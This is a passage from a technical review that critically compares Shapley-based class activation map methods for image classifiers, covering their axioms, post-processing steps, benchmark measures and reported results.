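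*Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) identifies the same fault in Grad-CAM, which can violate the null-player axiom whenever gradients vary across positions. Its remedy, Integrated Gradient CAM, scales the activations from a background signal, usually zeros, up to their real values and accumulates the gradients along the way. The result satisfies the axioms of the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value in which all players enter gradually and together. In the first cat example, the gradient for the face is 1 during the first half of this path and 0 during the second, so each face position gets 2, its exact Shapley value. The two values can differ, however. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ at $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the Aumann–Shapley values are 3 and −1, while the Shapley values are 2.5 and −0.5.

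LIFT-CAM could also give each position its own value by summing DeepLIFT's contributions over the channels at that position, instead of over the positions in each map. By DeepLIFT's summation-to-delta property, these values would add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ without correction. With a linear head, they would form the HiResCAM map.

### The weighted sum as a display choice

A defender of LIFT-CAM can reply that the weighted sum is meant to produce a useful map, not to divide the score. With average pooling, a Shapley weight is the class weight times the channel's mean activation. Using these weights is like running CAM with extra emphasis on the channels that are most active in the image, which could plausibly reduce clutter from many weakly active channels.

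This position is coherent, but the argument from fairness no longer supports it. The axioms justify using Shapley values to divide the score among channels, but they don't justify multiplying those values by the activations again, so the evidence for that step has to come from tests of the finished maps.

The choice of test matters a great deal. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues got different formulas when they gave their search program different metrics. With a metric for overlap with the region marked as correct on COVID X-rays, the program found a formula that matched the region better than the established methods did in their example. With a metric based on restoring the highest-ranked pixels to a blurred image, it found one close to Score-CAM, which was already the best of the existing methods.

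The less accurate map can also score better on a test. Draelos and Carin used networks for which HiResCAM is exact and asked crowd workers to compare its maps with Grad-CAM's for 250 image-class pairs. For dogs, workers judged Grad-CAM's highlight more focused on the animal in 53% of answers and chose HiResCAM's in 26%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly more with the labelled objects on a ResNet-34 variant, 31.8% to 29.1%. After working through one image step by step, Draelos and Carin suggest that Grad-CAM enlarges the highlight by overemphasising its top feature maps, some of which happen to cover more of the object.

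### Negative weights and the place of ReLU

A channel that lowers the score has a negative Shapley value, and its weighted map darkens the places where the channel is active. Double counting can darken them too much. For example, average pooling gives Shapley values of 3 and −1 when $A_1 = (2, 1, 1, 0)$ has a class weight of 3 and $A_2 = (8, 0, 0, 0)$ has a class weight of −0.5. CAM's map is $(2, 3, 3, 0)$, so the first cell raises the score on balance. Shapley weights give $(-2, 3, 3, 0)$, and ReLU then sets that cell to zero.

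Selvaraju and colleagues added the final ReLU to keep only the features with a positive influence on the class, as they expected negative pixels to belong to other categories. Cai also defends placing ReLU after the sum over channels, arguing that a position with a positive Shapley value raised the score and should be highlighted.

That defence applies to maps whose cells are Shapley values, such as HiResCAM's on a linear head. With one weight per channel, a cell can have the wrong sign, as in the example above. Where the positive filter goes also depends on how a method combines the channels. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) describes CAM on average-pooling networks as a sum followed by a positive filter. One of the paper's own methods combines the channels with a norm, which is never negative, so it has to apply the filter before combining them.

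ReLU discards information wherever it is applied. A map of $(4, -1, 2, 0)$ adds up to 5 before ReLU and 6 after it. ReLU also breaks linearity. If the "cat" map is $(3, -1)$ and the "dog" map is $(1, -2)$, the map for the difference between the logits is $(2, 1)$. The right side favours "cat" because it counts less against "cat" than against "dog". Applying ReLU to the two maps before subtracting gives $(2, 0)$, which loses that evidence. Cai acknowledges that the map before ReLU may be the actual explanation, since some regions do count against a prediction. Showing positive and negative cells in different colours would preserve the negative evidence.

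### What min-max normalisation erases

The last step subtracts the smallest value in the map and divides by the range. This removes constant factors and any contribution that is the same in every cell. In the first example of this section, both $(19, 3, 3, 3)$ and $(11, 3, 3, 3)$ become $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. This hides the double counting, but it also hides $A_2$, which supplied 3 of the logit's 5 points. Dividing by the maximum without subtracting the minimum would leave CAM's other three cells at 0.27.

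Normalisation also hides the strength of the evidence. The brightest cell is always 1, whether the activations raised the logit by 50 or by 0.5, so a map for a very unlikely class can look as bright as one for the predicted class. If ReLU is removed and the other steps stay the same, a map with only negative cells still gets a bright spot, at the place that counts least against the class. A repaired map could instead keep its unnormalised values and include a colour bar in logits, which would show that the first cell accounts for 2.75 points out of 5.

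The choice also affects benchmarks, because many of them multiply the image by the normalised map and measure the score again. Jung and Oh note that such tests tend to favour maps of large magnitude. Since every normalised map peaks at 1, "large magnitude" must mean that the map is bright over more of the image.

### Enlarging a coarse grid

Upsampling adds no information about the model. Two details inside the same cell of a VGG16 map, such as a small lesion and the healthy tissue beside it, share one measured value. Any difference between them in the upsampled map comes from interpolation with neighbouring cells.

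Bilinear interpolation also spreads a highlight beyond its cell. Zhou and colleagues draw a box around the area where the map exceeds 20% of its maximum. A single active cell gives the narrowest box this procedure can produce with any weights, about 1.6 cells wide. That is 26 pixels on VGG16's 14×14 grid and 51 pixels on a 7×7 grid.

Jung and Oh apply ReLU before upsampling, and this order affects the map. If two neighbouring cells have values of 4 and −4, ReLU changes the −4 to 0, so the interpolated value halfway between them is 2. Upsampling first would give 0 at that point, and ReLU would then set the half nearer the negative cell to zero.

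A finer grid seems to help with finding objects. Zhou and colleagues attributed GoogLeNet's poor localisation to its 7×7 grid. They removed some of its later layers to get a 14×14 grid, added a convolutional layer and trained the network further. The localisation error fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, where an image counted as a success if any of the top five predictions had the right class and box. The new network classified images slightly less accurately. The other changes may have contributed to the improvement, and the resulting maps explain the modified network rather than the original.

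Taking the maps from an earlier layer gives a finer grid without changing the network, but channel weights work poorly there. An early channel may respond to edges all over the photograph, and a single weight can't separate the edges of the cat from those of the sofa. Exact Shapley weights couldn't separate them either, since they also give each channel one number. Rebuffi and colleagues found that features become less specific to a class closer to the input, and that averaging the gradients over positions removes the class information that remains. They use this to explain why Grad-CAM's maps are meaningless at some earlier layers.

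To add fine detail, such as a cat's stripes, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method. Draelos and Carin cite a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that this combination gives convincing pictures even when the network's parameters are random, so the detail may reflect the photograph more than the model. *CAMERAS* combines activation maps and gradients from several image scales. Rebuffi and colleagues took a weighted average of the maps from all layers, which for several methods located objects better than the best single layer. If the individual maps are normalised first, their average no longer divides a score among the parts of the image. Averaging repaired maps with weights that add up to 1 would avoid this. Each map's total is the logit minus what the rest of the network returns when that layer is all zeros,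 and the combined total is the weighted average of those differences.

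## Do Shapley weights give better maps

Since the axioms don't carry over from the weights to the finished map, the case for Shapley weights depends on how well the maps perform in tests. Jung and Oh tested SHAP-CAM and LIFT-CAM, Zheng and colleagues tested Shap-CAM, and Cai tested ShapleyCAM. All of them found that their own methods beat Grad-CAM on most measures, but the margins range from a few hundredths of a percentage point to many percentage points.

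### What the tests measure

Nobody knows the correct saliency map for a real photograph, so most tests alter the photograph and see how the classifier responds. Let $X$ be the image and $M$ the finished map, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The product $X \circ M$ keeps the highlighted regions and darkens the rest, and $X \circ (1 - M)$ does the reverse. Write $Y$, $O$ and $D$ for the target class's probability on the full image, on $X \circ M$ and on $X \circ (1 - M)$. Three common measures are:

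- Average drop: the mean of $\max(0,\, Y - O)/Y$ over all images, as a percentage. Lower is better.
- Increase in confidence: the percentage of images for which $O$ is higher than $Y$. Higher is better.
- Average drop in deletion: the mean of $(Y - D)/Y$, as a percentage. Higher is better.

Suppose $Y$, $O$ and $D$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 for one image, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6 for another. The average drop is 12.5%, because the second image's rise from 0.5 to 0.7 counts as zero, and the increase in confidence is 50%. The drop in deletion is 27.5% by Jung and Oh's formula, which subtracts the second image's rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Cai counts such rises as zero, which gives 37.5%.

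Masking tests tend to give higher scores to maps that are bright over more of the image. Cai describes an extreme case, Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel but one the same weight. Masking with this map leaves the image practically unchanged, so it gets nearly perfect scores for average drop and increase in confidence, although it explains nothing.

ADCC, from the paper that introduced Fake-CAM, penalises such maps. It combines the average drop (AD) with complexity (Com), the average brightness of the map, and coherency (Coh), the correlation between the map for $X$ and a new map computed for $X \circ M$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With all three written as fractions,

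$$\mathrm{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{\mathrm{Coh}} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{Com}} + \frac{1}{1 - \mathrm{AD}}}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so one very bad component makes the whole score low. Fake-CAM has a complexity close to 1 and therefore an ADCC close to 0.

Insertion and deletion curves use only the ranking of the pixels. Insertion adds pixels to an empty image, starting with the highest-ranked, and deletion removes them from the full image in the same order. The score is the area under the class probability curve, which should be high for insertion and low for deletion.

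Even exact Shapley values needn't give the best curves. In the cat game with a redundant pair, no ranking is best for both insertion and deletion. Shapley values rank the two face maps first and the tail last. Inserting the maps in that order gives scores of 0, 6, 6 and 8, which average 5. Inserting one face map, then the tail, then the other face map gives 0, 6, 8 and 8, which average 5.5. For deletion, where a lower average is better, the Shapley order gives the best possible average, 4, while the order that is best for insertion gives 5.5.

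The energy-based pointing game measures what percentage of the map's total brightness falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. It doesn't use the classifier's response. A uniform map's score equals the percentage of the image that the box covers, so a score means little unless we know how large the objects are.

### Does a better estimate give a better map?

Jung and Oh tested this directly by computing SHAP-CAM maps from 1, 10 and 100 random orders. They used VGG16 and 1,000 images from each dataset, and averaged the results over ten runs. The average drops were:

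| Orders | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.16 | 22.93 | 23.98 |
| 10 | 27.54 | 17.53 | 19.07 |
| 100 | 27.48 | 16.71 | 18.27 |

The other two measures improved as well. On VOC, the increase in confidence rose from 37.4% to 43.6%, but on ImageNet it rose only from 25.9% to 26.4%.

The gain is small on ImageNet, probably because one order already gives a good estimate there. Separate single-order runs agreed much more closely on ImageNet than on VOC or COCO. If the runs' errors are independent, the cosine similarity between one run's weights and the exact Shapley values is about 0.94 on ImageNet, 0.62 on VOC and 0.67 on COCO. Ten orders would raise it to about 0.99, 0.93 and 0.94. This fits the table, where most of the improvement on VOC and COCO comes from the first ten orders.

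Jung and Oh conclude that weights closer to the Shapley values give maps that locate the object more effectively. The experiment supports this for SHAP-CAM, but it can't separate the benefit of approaching the Shapley value from the benefit of less noise. Averaging more samples would probably also improve weights that approach another target, such as an average that counts every coalition equally. Comparing the two kinds of weights with the same number of evaluations would show whether the Shapley value is the better target.

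The accuracy of the weights doesn't fully determine how a map scores. On ImageNet, LIFT-CAM's weights are about as accurate as an average over three or four orders, but its average drop on the same images was 29.15, worse than the 28.16 for a single order. Its increase in confidence was also lower, at 25.2%, although its drop in deletion was slightly better. On VOC, its weights are about as accurate as an average over nine orders, and its average drop of 17.15 was slightly better than that of ten orders.

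### LIFT-CAM against five other methods

Jung and Oh compared LIFT-CAM with five other methods on the same images. The curves and the pointing game use 1,000 ImageNet images each.

| Method | Average drop, ImageNet | Average drop, VOC | Drop in deletion, ImageNet | Insertion area | Deletion area | Brightness in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIFT-CAM | 29.15 | 17.15 | 32.95 | 0.471 | 0.087 | 52.4% |
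| Ablation-CAM | 29.41 | 25.49 | 32.52 | 0.469 | 0.087 | 51.9% |
| Score-CAM | 29.91 | 17.49 | 27.52 | 0.435 | 0.100 | 51.1% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.53 | 17.20 | 27.98 | 0.435 | 0.097 | 49.1% |
| XGrad-CAM | 31.36 | 30.04 | 30.48 | 0.446 | 0.088 | 47.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 31.89 | 30.73 | 30.60 | 0.443 | 0.089 | 47.8% |

LIFT-CAM has the best result in every column, although its deletion area differs from Ablation-CAM's only in the fourth decimal place. Elsewhere, it lost on only one measure, the drop in deletion on COCO, where it scored 26.34 and Ablation-CAM scored 26.75. It also beat Grad-CAM on a network that answers questions about pictures, with an average drop of 14.14 compared with 16.71.

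Some of the leads are tiny. LIFT-CAM increased confidence on 25.2% of the ImageNet images and XGrad-CAM on 25.0%, a difference of two images in 1,000. The margin on VOC was more convincing, with 38.7% for LIFT-CAM and 34.4% for the runner-up, Ablation-CAM.

Methods whose weights are closer to the Shapley values rank higher on some measures but not others. For the drop in deletion on ImageNet, the six methods rank in the same order as they do for cosine similarity to the Shapley weights. For the insertion area, only Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM swap places. But the average drop on VOC doesn't follow this pattern. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, whose weights are far from the Shapley values, nearly match LIFT-CAM, while Ablation-CAM, whose weights are close to them, is more than eight points worse. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM may do well here because their maps stay bright over more of the image. Score-CAM's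 weights are all positive, so no term in its weighted sum darkens the map. Reporting the average brightness of each method's maps would help check this explanation.

### Shap-CAM and its baselines

Zheng and colleagues also used VGG16, with 2,000 random ImageNet images. Shap-CAM had an average drop of 28.0, compared with 31.5 for Score-CAM and 47.8 for Grad-CAM. The increase in confidence was 31.8% for Shap-CAM, 30.6% for Score-CAM and 19.6% for Grad-CAM. On VOC, the average drops for Shap-CAM, Score-CAM and Grad-CAM were 13.2, 15.6 and 28.5, respectively.

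Zheng and colleagues probably took their baseline figures from the original Score-CAM paper, so the comparison needs some caution. The average drops for Score-CAM and Grad-CAM are identical to the ones in that paper, which also used 2,000 random images, and two independent random samples would hardly ever match to the decimal. If so, Shap-CAM may have been tested on different images from its competitors. The masking may also differ, because Zheng and colleagues limit the number of positive pixels in each map without stating the limit.

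The localisation results are much closer. In the pointing game on VGG16, 40.45% of Shap-CAM's brightness fell inside the object's bounding box, compared with 39.95% for Grad-CAM and 40.16% for Grad-CAM++. On a ResNet-18, Shap-CAM scored 41.28% and Grad-CAM 40.90%. The paper gives the sample size as 2,000 images in one place and 500 in another. It shows only example images for insertion and deletion, with no averages.

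In a less common test, Zheng and colleagues trained a small "student" network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs, and penalised it when its saliency maps differed from those of a larger "teacher" network. The student's error was 6.78% with ordinary training, 6.86% with Grad-CAM maps, 6.74% with Grad-CAM++ maps and 6.69% with Shap-CAM maps. Shap-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM++ is five images out of the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set. Training the same student again from a different random start could easily change the result by that much, and the paper gives only one figure for each method.

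### ShapleyCAM on twelve networks

Cai ran a much larger test, with 12 networks and all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set. The baseline drew each channel's weight at random between −1 and 1. All methods used the ReST score, and the target was the class the network predicted, whether or not the prediction was correct.

Using the predicted class as the target makes it possible to study the network's mistakes. In one example, a ResNet-18 mistook a tiger shark for a hammerhead, and the map highlighted only the shark's tail. If the target had been the true label, the map would have explained a class the network didn't predict.

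The table shows ADCC for a selection of the networks:

| Network and layer | Random weights | Grad-CAM | ShapleyCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, before pooling | 45.36 | 77.10 | 77.22 |
| ResNet-50, before pooling | 48.77 | 78.64 | 78.77 |
| VGG16, before pooling | 46.40 | 78.14 | 78.25 |
| EfficientNet-B0, before pooling | 49.52 | 80.64 | 80.70 |
| Swin-T, before pooling | 45.42 | 75.14 | 75.19 |
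| Swin-L, before pooling | 46.99 | 74.81 | 74.89 |
| Swin-T, inside the last block | 46.54 | 28.99 | 40.63 |
| Swin-S, inside the last block | 49.21 | 35.16 | 49.03 |
| Swin-B, inside the last block | 48.24 | 27.44 | 48.44 |
| Swin-L, inside the last block | 48.09 | 34.48 | 42.82 |

Before pooling, ShapleyCAM beat Grad-CAM on all 12 networks, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. But the lead was never more than 0.15 points, while both methods beat random weights by about 30 points. On ResNet-18, the average drop was 18.71 for ShapleyCAM and 18.73 for Grad-CAM. ShapleyCAM increased confidence on 33.92% of images and Grad-CAM on 33.77%, a difference of about 75 images in 50,000. A person comparing the two maps would probably not notice a difference.

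The choice of score matters much more. In the earlier comparison of scores on the ResNet-18, even Grad-CAM with the ordinary logit had a higher ADCC than ShapleyCAM with ReST. The "Grad-CAM with ReST" row in that comparison seems to be mislabeled, because all six of its values match ShapleyCAM's in the main table.

The results on VGG16 also show that maps closer to the Shapley values don't necessarily score better. ShapleyCAM-H, which keeps the positions' Shapley values for the approximated game, had a slightly higher ADCC than ShapleyCAM (78.49 vs. 78.25), but it increased confidence on fewer images (27.85% vs. 30.12%) and had a smaller drop in deletion. XGrad-CAM, which doesn't use the Shapley value, did better than both on all three measures.

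### Swin transformers

On the four Swin transformers, ShapleyCAM's small lead over Grad-CAM before pooling came almost entirely from coherency. Grad-CAM did very slightly better on all four models in both the increase in confidence and the drop in deletion. On Swin-S and Swin-L, LayerCAM, which sets negative gradients to zero, had a higher ADCC than both ShapleyCAM and Grad-CAM.

The results were very different for maps from the first normalisation layer of the last block, where ShapleyCAM scored up to 21 points more than Grad-CAM. It still did no better than random weights, apart from an insignificant 0.2-point lead on Swin-B. Its lead over Grad-CAM means little because Grad-CAM did much worse than random weights at this layer.

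ShapleyCAM-E and the first-order method it builds on were the only methods clearly better than random in this layer, with ADCC scores between 65 and 70. Cai doubts that these scores reflect good explanations. One test used a photograph of a cat and a dog, with "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, as the target class because a ResNet-18 ranked it least likely. ShapleyCAM-E, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ still highlighted the animals, while Grad-CAM and ShapleyCAM highlighted almost nothing. A method that highlights the main object regardless of the target class can do well on masking tests, because the predicted class is usually the main object.

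### The same method with three different scores

Grad-CAM's average drop for VGG16 on ImageNet is 31.89 in Jung and Oh's paper, 47.8 in Zheng and colleagues' and 22.67 in Cai's. Samples of a thousand images or more don't differ by 25 points by chance, so the differences must come from the procedures. Zheng and colleagues keep fewer pixels, which makes a larger drop likely. Cai's ReST score made the maps brighter and lowered the average drop by more than 11 points on the ResNet-18, and it probably has a similar effect on VGG16.

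Scores from different papers can't be compared, because Grad-CAM's own score varies between these papers by far more than the Shapley methods differ from each other. Shap-CAM scores 28.0, LIFT-CAM 29.15, and ShapleyCAM 22.68 on VGG16, where lower is better. No one tested the three side by side. Zheng and colleagues didn't include LIFT-CAM, and Cai didn't include LIFT-CAM or Shap-CAM. It is still an open question whether channels or positions make better players for a saliency map.

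### Tests that resemble the game

A Shapley weight measures how the score changes when components are removed, and the masking tests measure how it changes when pixels are masked. A method could therefore do well on the tests because it was designed to measure the same kind of change. The method and the test can also share errors. If a network treats dark areas as evidence for a class, as in the ultrasound example, the test's measure of the explanation's quality will include that reaction.

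The results only partly support this objection. On ImageNet, the three methods in Jung and Oh's comparison that measure the effect of removal or masking (LIFT-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM) had the three lowest average drops. But Score-CAM had the worst insertion and deletion areas of the six methods, even though it computes its weights by masking the photograph with a map, which is almost exactly what the test does. SHAP-CAM and LIFT-CAM instead switch off channels inside the network, which is quite different from darkening pixels. So resemblance to the test can't explain the whole ranking. Repeating the tests with blurred or inpainted pixels would show how much the ranking depends on darkening.

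### Searching for the best score directly

A program can search for the ranking that does best on insertion curves. Gu and colleagues divide each image into 64 regions and build on a greedy search, which repeatedly adds the region that raises the class probability most. Their method, TRACE, first looks for a good small set of regions by trying random sets of a fixed size, keeping the best and then drawing their regions more often. The greedy search continues from the best set found.

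On images that the model CLIP ViT-L/14 classified correctly, starting from this set raised the insertion area from 0.843 to 0.868. With a ResNet-101, the insertion area rose from 0.841 to 0.848, but the deletion area worsened from 0.130 to 0.142. As in the cat game, the best ranking for insertion isn't the best for deletion.

Gu and colleagues also tested two models that answer questions about pictures, using cases where the model had wrongly claimed to see an object or made a similar mistake. When shown only the regions TRACE selected, one model answered 255 of 270 cases correctly and the other 288 of 300. A CAM-style method corrected about 70%, even though it could try masks of every size.

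The circularity objection is much stronger here than for Shapley weights, because the search maximises the class probability with only the selected regions visible, and the insertion curve averages that same probability. Corrected answers are more useful in practice. They show that the model answers correctly when given those regions, but not which regions led it to the wrong answer.

These results also don't show that search beats Shapley values, because Gu and colleagues list no Shapley method among their baselines. A fair comparison would be easy to run, since the search with TRACE takes about 3,700 evaluations per image on the ResNet-101, or 58 per region, which is enough for the better Shapley estimators to work well. Search would probably do better on insertion, because Shapley values tend to rank duplicate regions next to each other, but the result on deletion is harder to predict.

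### Watermarks and salience

Localisation tests assume that the model relied on the object, so a map that correctly showed the model relying on something else would score low. For this reason, Cai left out tests of overlap with the labelled object.

A controlled experiment by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, shows how much can go wrong. They trained 25 networks to tell cats from dogs in each of three settings. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images, so it helped predict the class. In the second, it appeared on half the images of each class, and in the third it never appeared.

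The models in the first setting learned to use the watermark as a clue. Given a random dog image and a random cat image, they scored the dog image as more dog-like 92% of the time, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was no longer associated with either class. A good explanation should therefore give the watermark much more importance for these models than for those that saw it equally often on cats and dogs.

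Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley-style values for pixels. When the watermark was visible, its area got about twice the image's average importance in all three settings. Without the watermark, the same area got about the average. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the area's importance, while whether it had been a useful clue or equally common on both classes explained only 2% to 3%. A simple edge detector that doesn't use the model produced similar pictures.

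When the colour scale was reversed so that dark pixels had high numbers, Gradient SHAP gave the watermark less importance than the same area without it. The images looked the same to a human viewer, and the retrained models were about equally accurate. This is probably because Gradient SHAP multiplies gradients by each pixel's distance from a baseline, and reversing the scale changes that distance.

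Part of this is a disagreement about what importance means. Models trained on images without the watermark ranked dogs above cats slightly less reliably when it appeared. A Shapley value should reflect that effect, whether or not the watermark predicts the class. Clark and colleagues also took absolute values, which hides whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". But neither point explains why the maps were nearly the same for models that relied on the watermark and models whose training gave them no reason to.

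The study used one type of convolutional network and no CAM methods, so it doesn't show that Shapley-weighted activation maps have the same fault. They may, though, because sharp edges activate many channels strongly and LIFT-CAM counts the size of an activation twice. Running LIFT-CAM and Grad-CAM on the three sets of models would test this.

Clark and colleagues raise a related problem with masking tests. Suppose a watermark covers part of a cat's ear, and the network uses the visible part of the watermark to infer what the ear looks like underneath. The watermark carries no information about the class, but removing it still lowers the score, so a deletion test favours maps that highlight it. This result is correct if the map should show what the model used, but it can mislead a reader who wants to find false clues in the training data.

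### Checks that are still missing

The three papers on Shapley-based CAM methods report no significance tests in their main texts. Such tests would be simple to add, because most comparisons use the same images for every method. They matter most when results differ by only a few images in a thousand.

The papers also do not report a parameter-randomisation check, which replaces the network's learned parameters with random numbers and recomputes the map. If the map hardly changes, it reflects the photograph more than the model. Cai's orchid example tests something similar by changing the target class, but only on one image.

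These papers also include no user studies, so they provide no evidence that Shapley weights help people predict a model's decisions or notice its mistakes. Independent comparisons are scarce too. Domeniconi and colleagues' test on artificial images includes ShapleyCAM but doesn't repeat the tests above. Sahar and colleagues' review of earlier CAM methods mentions none of the four Shapley-based ones.
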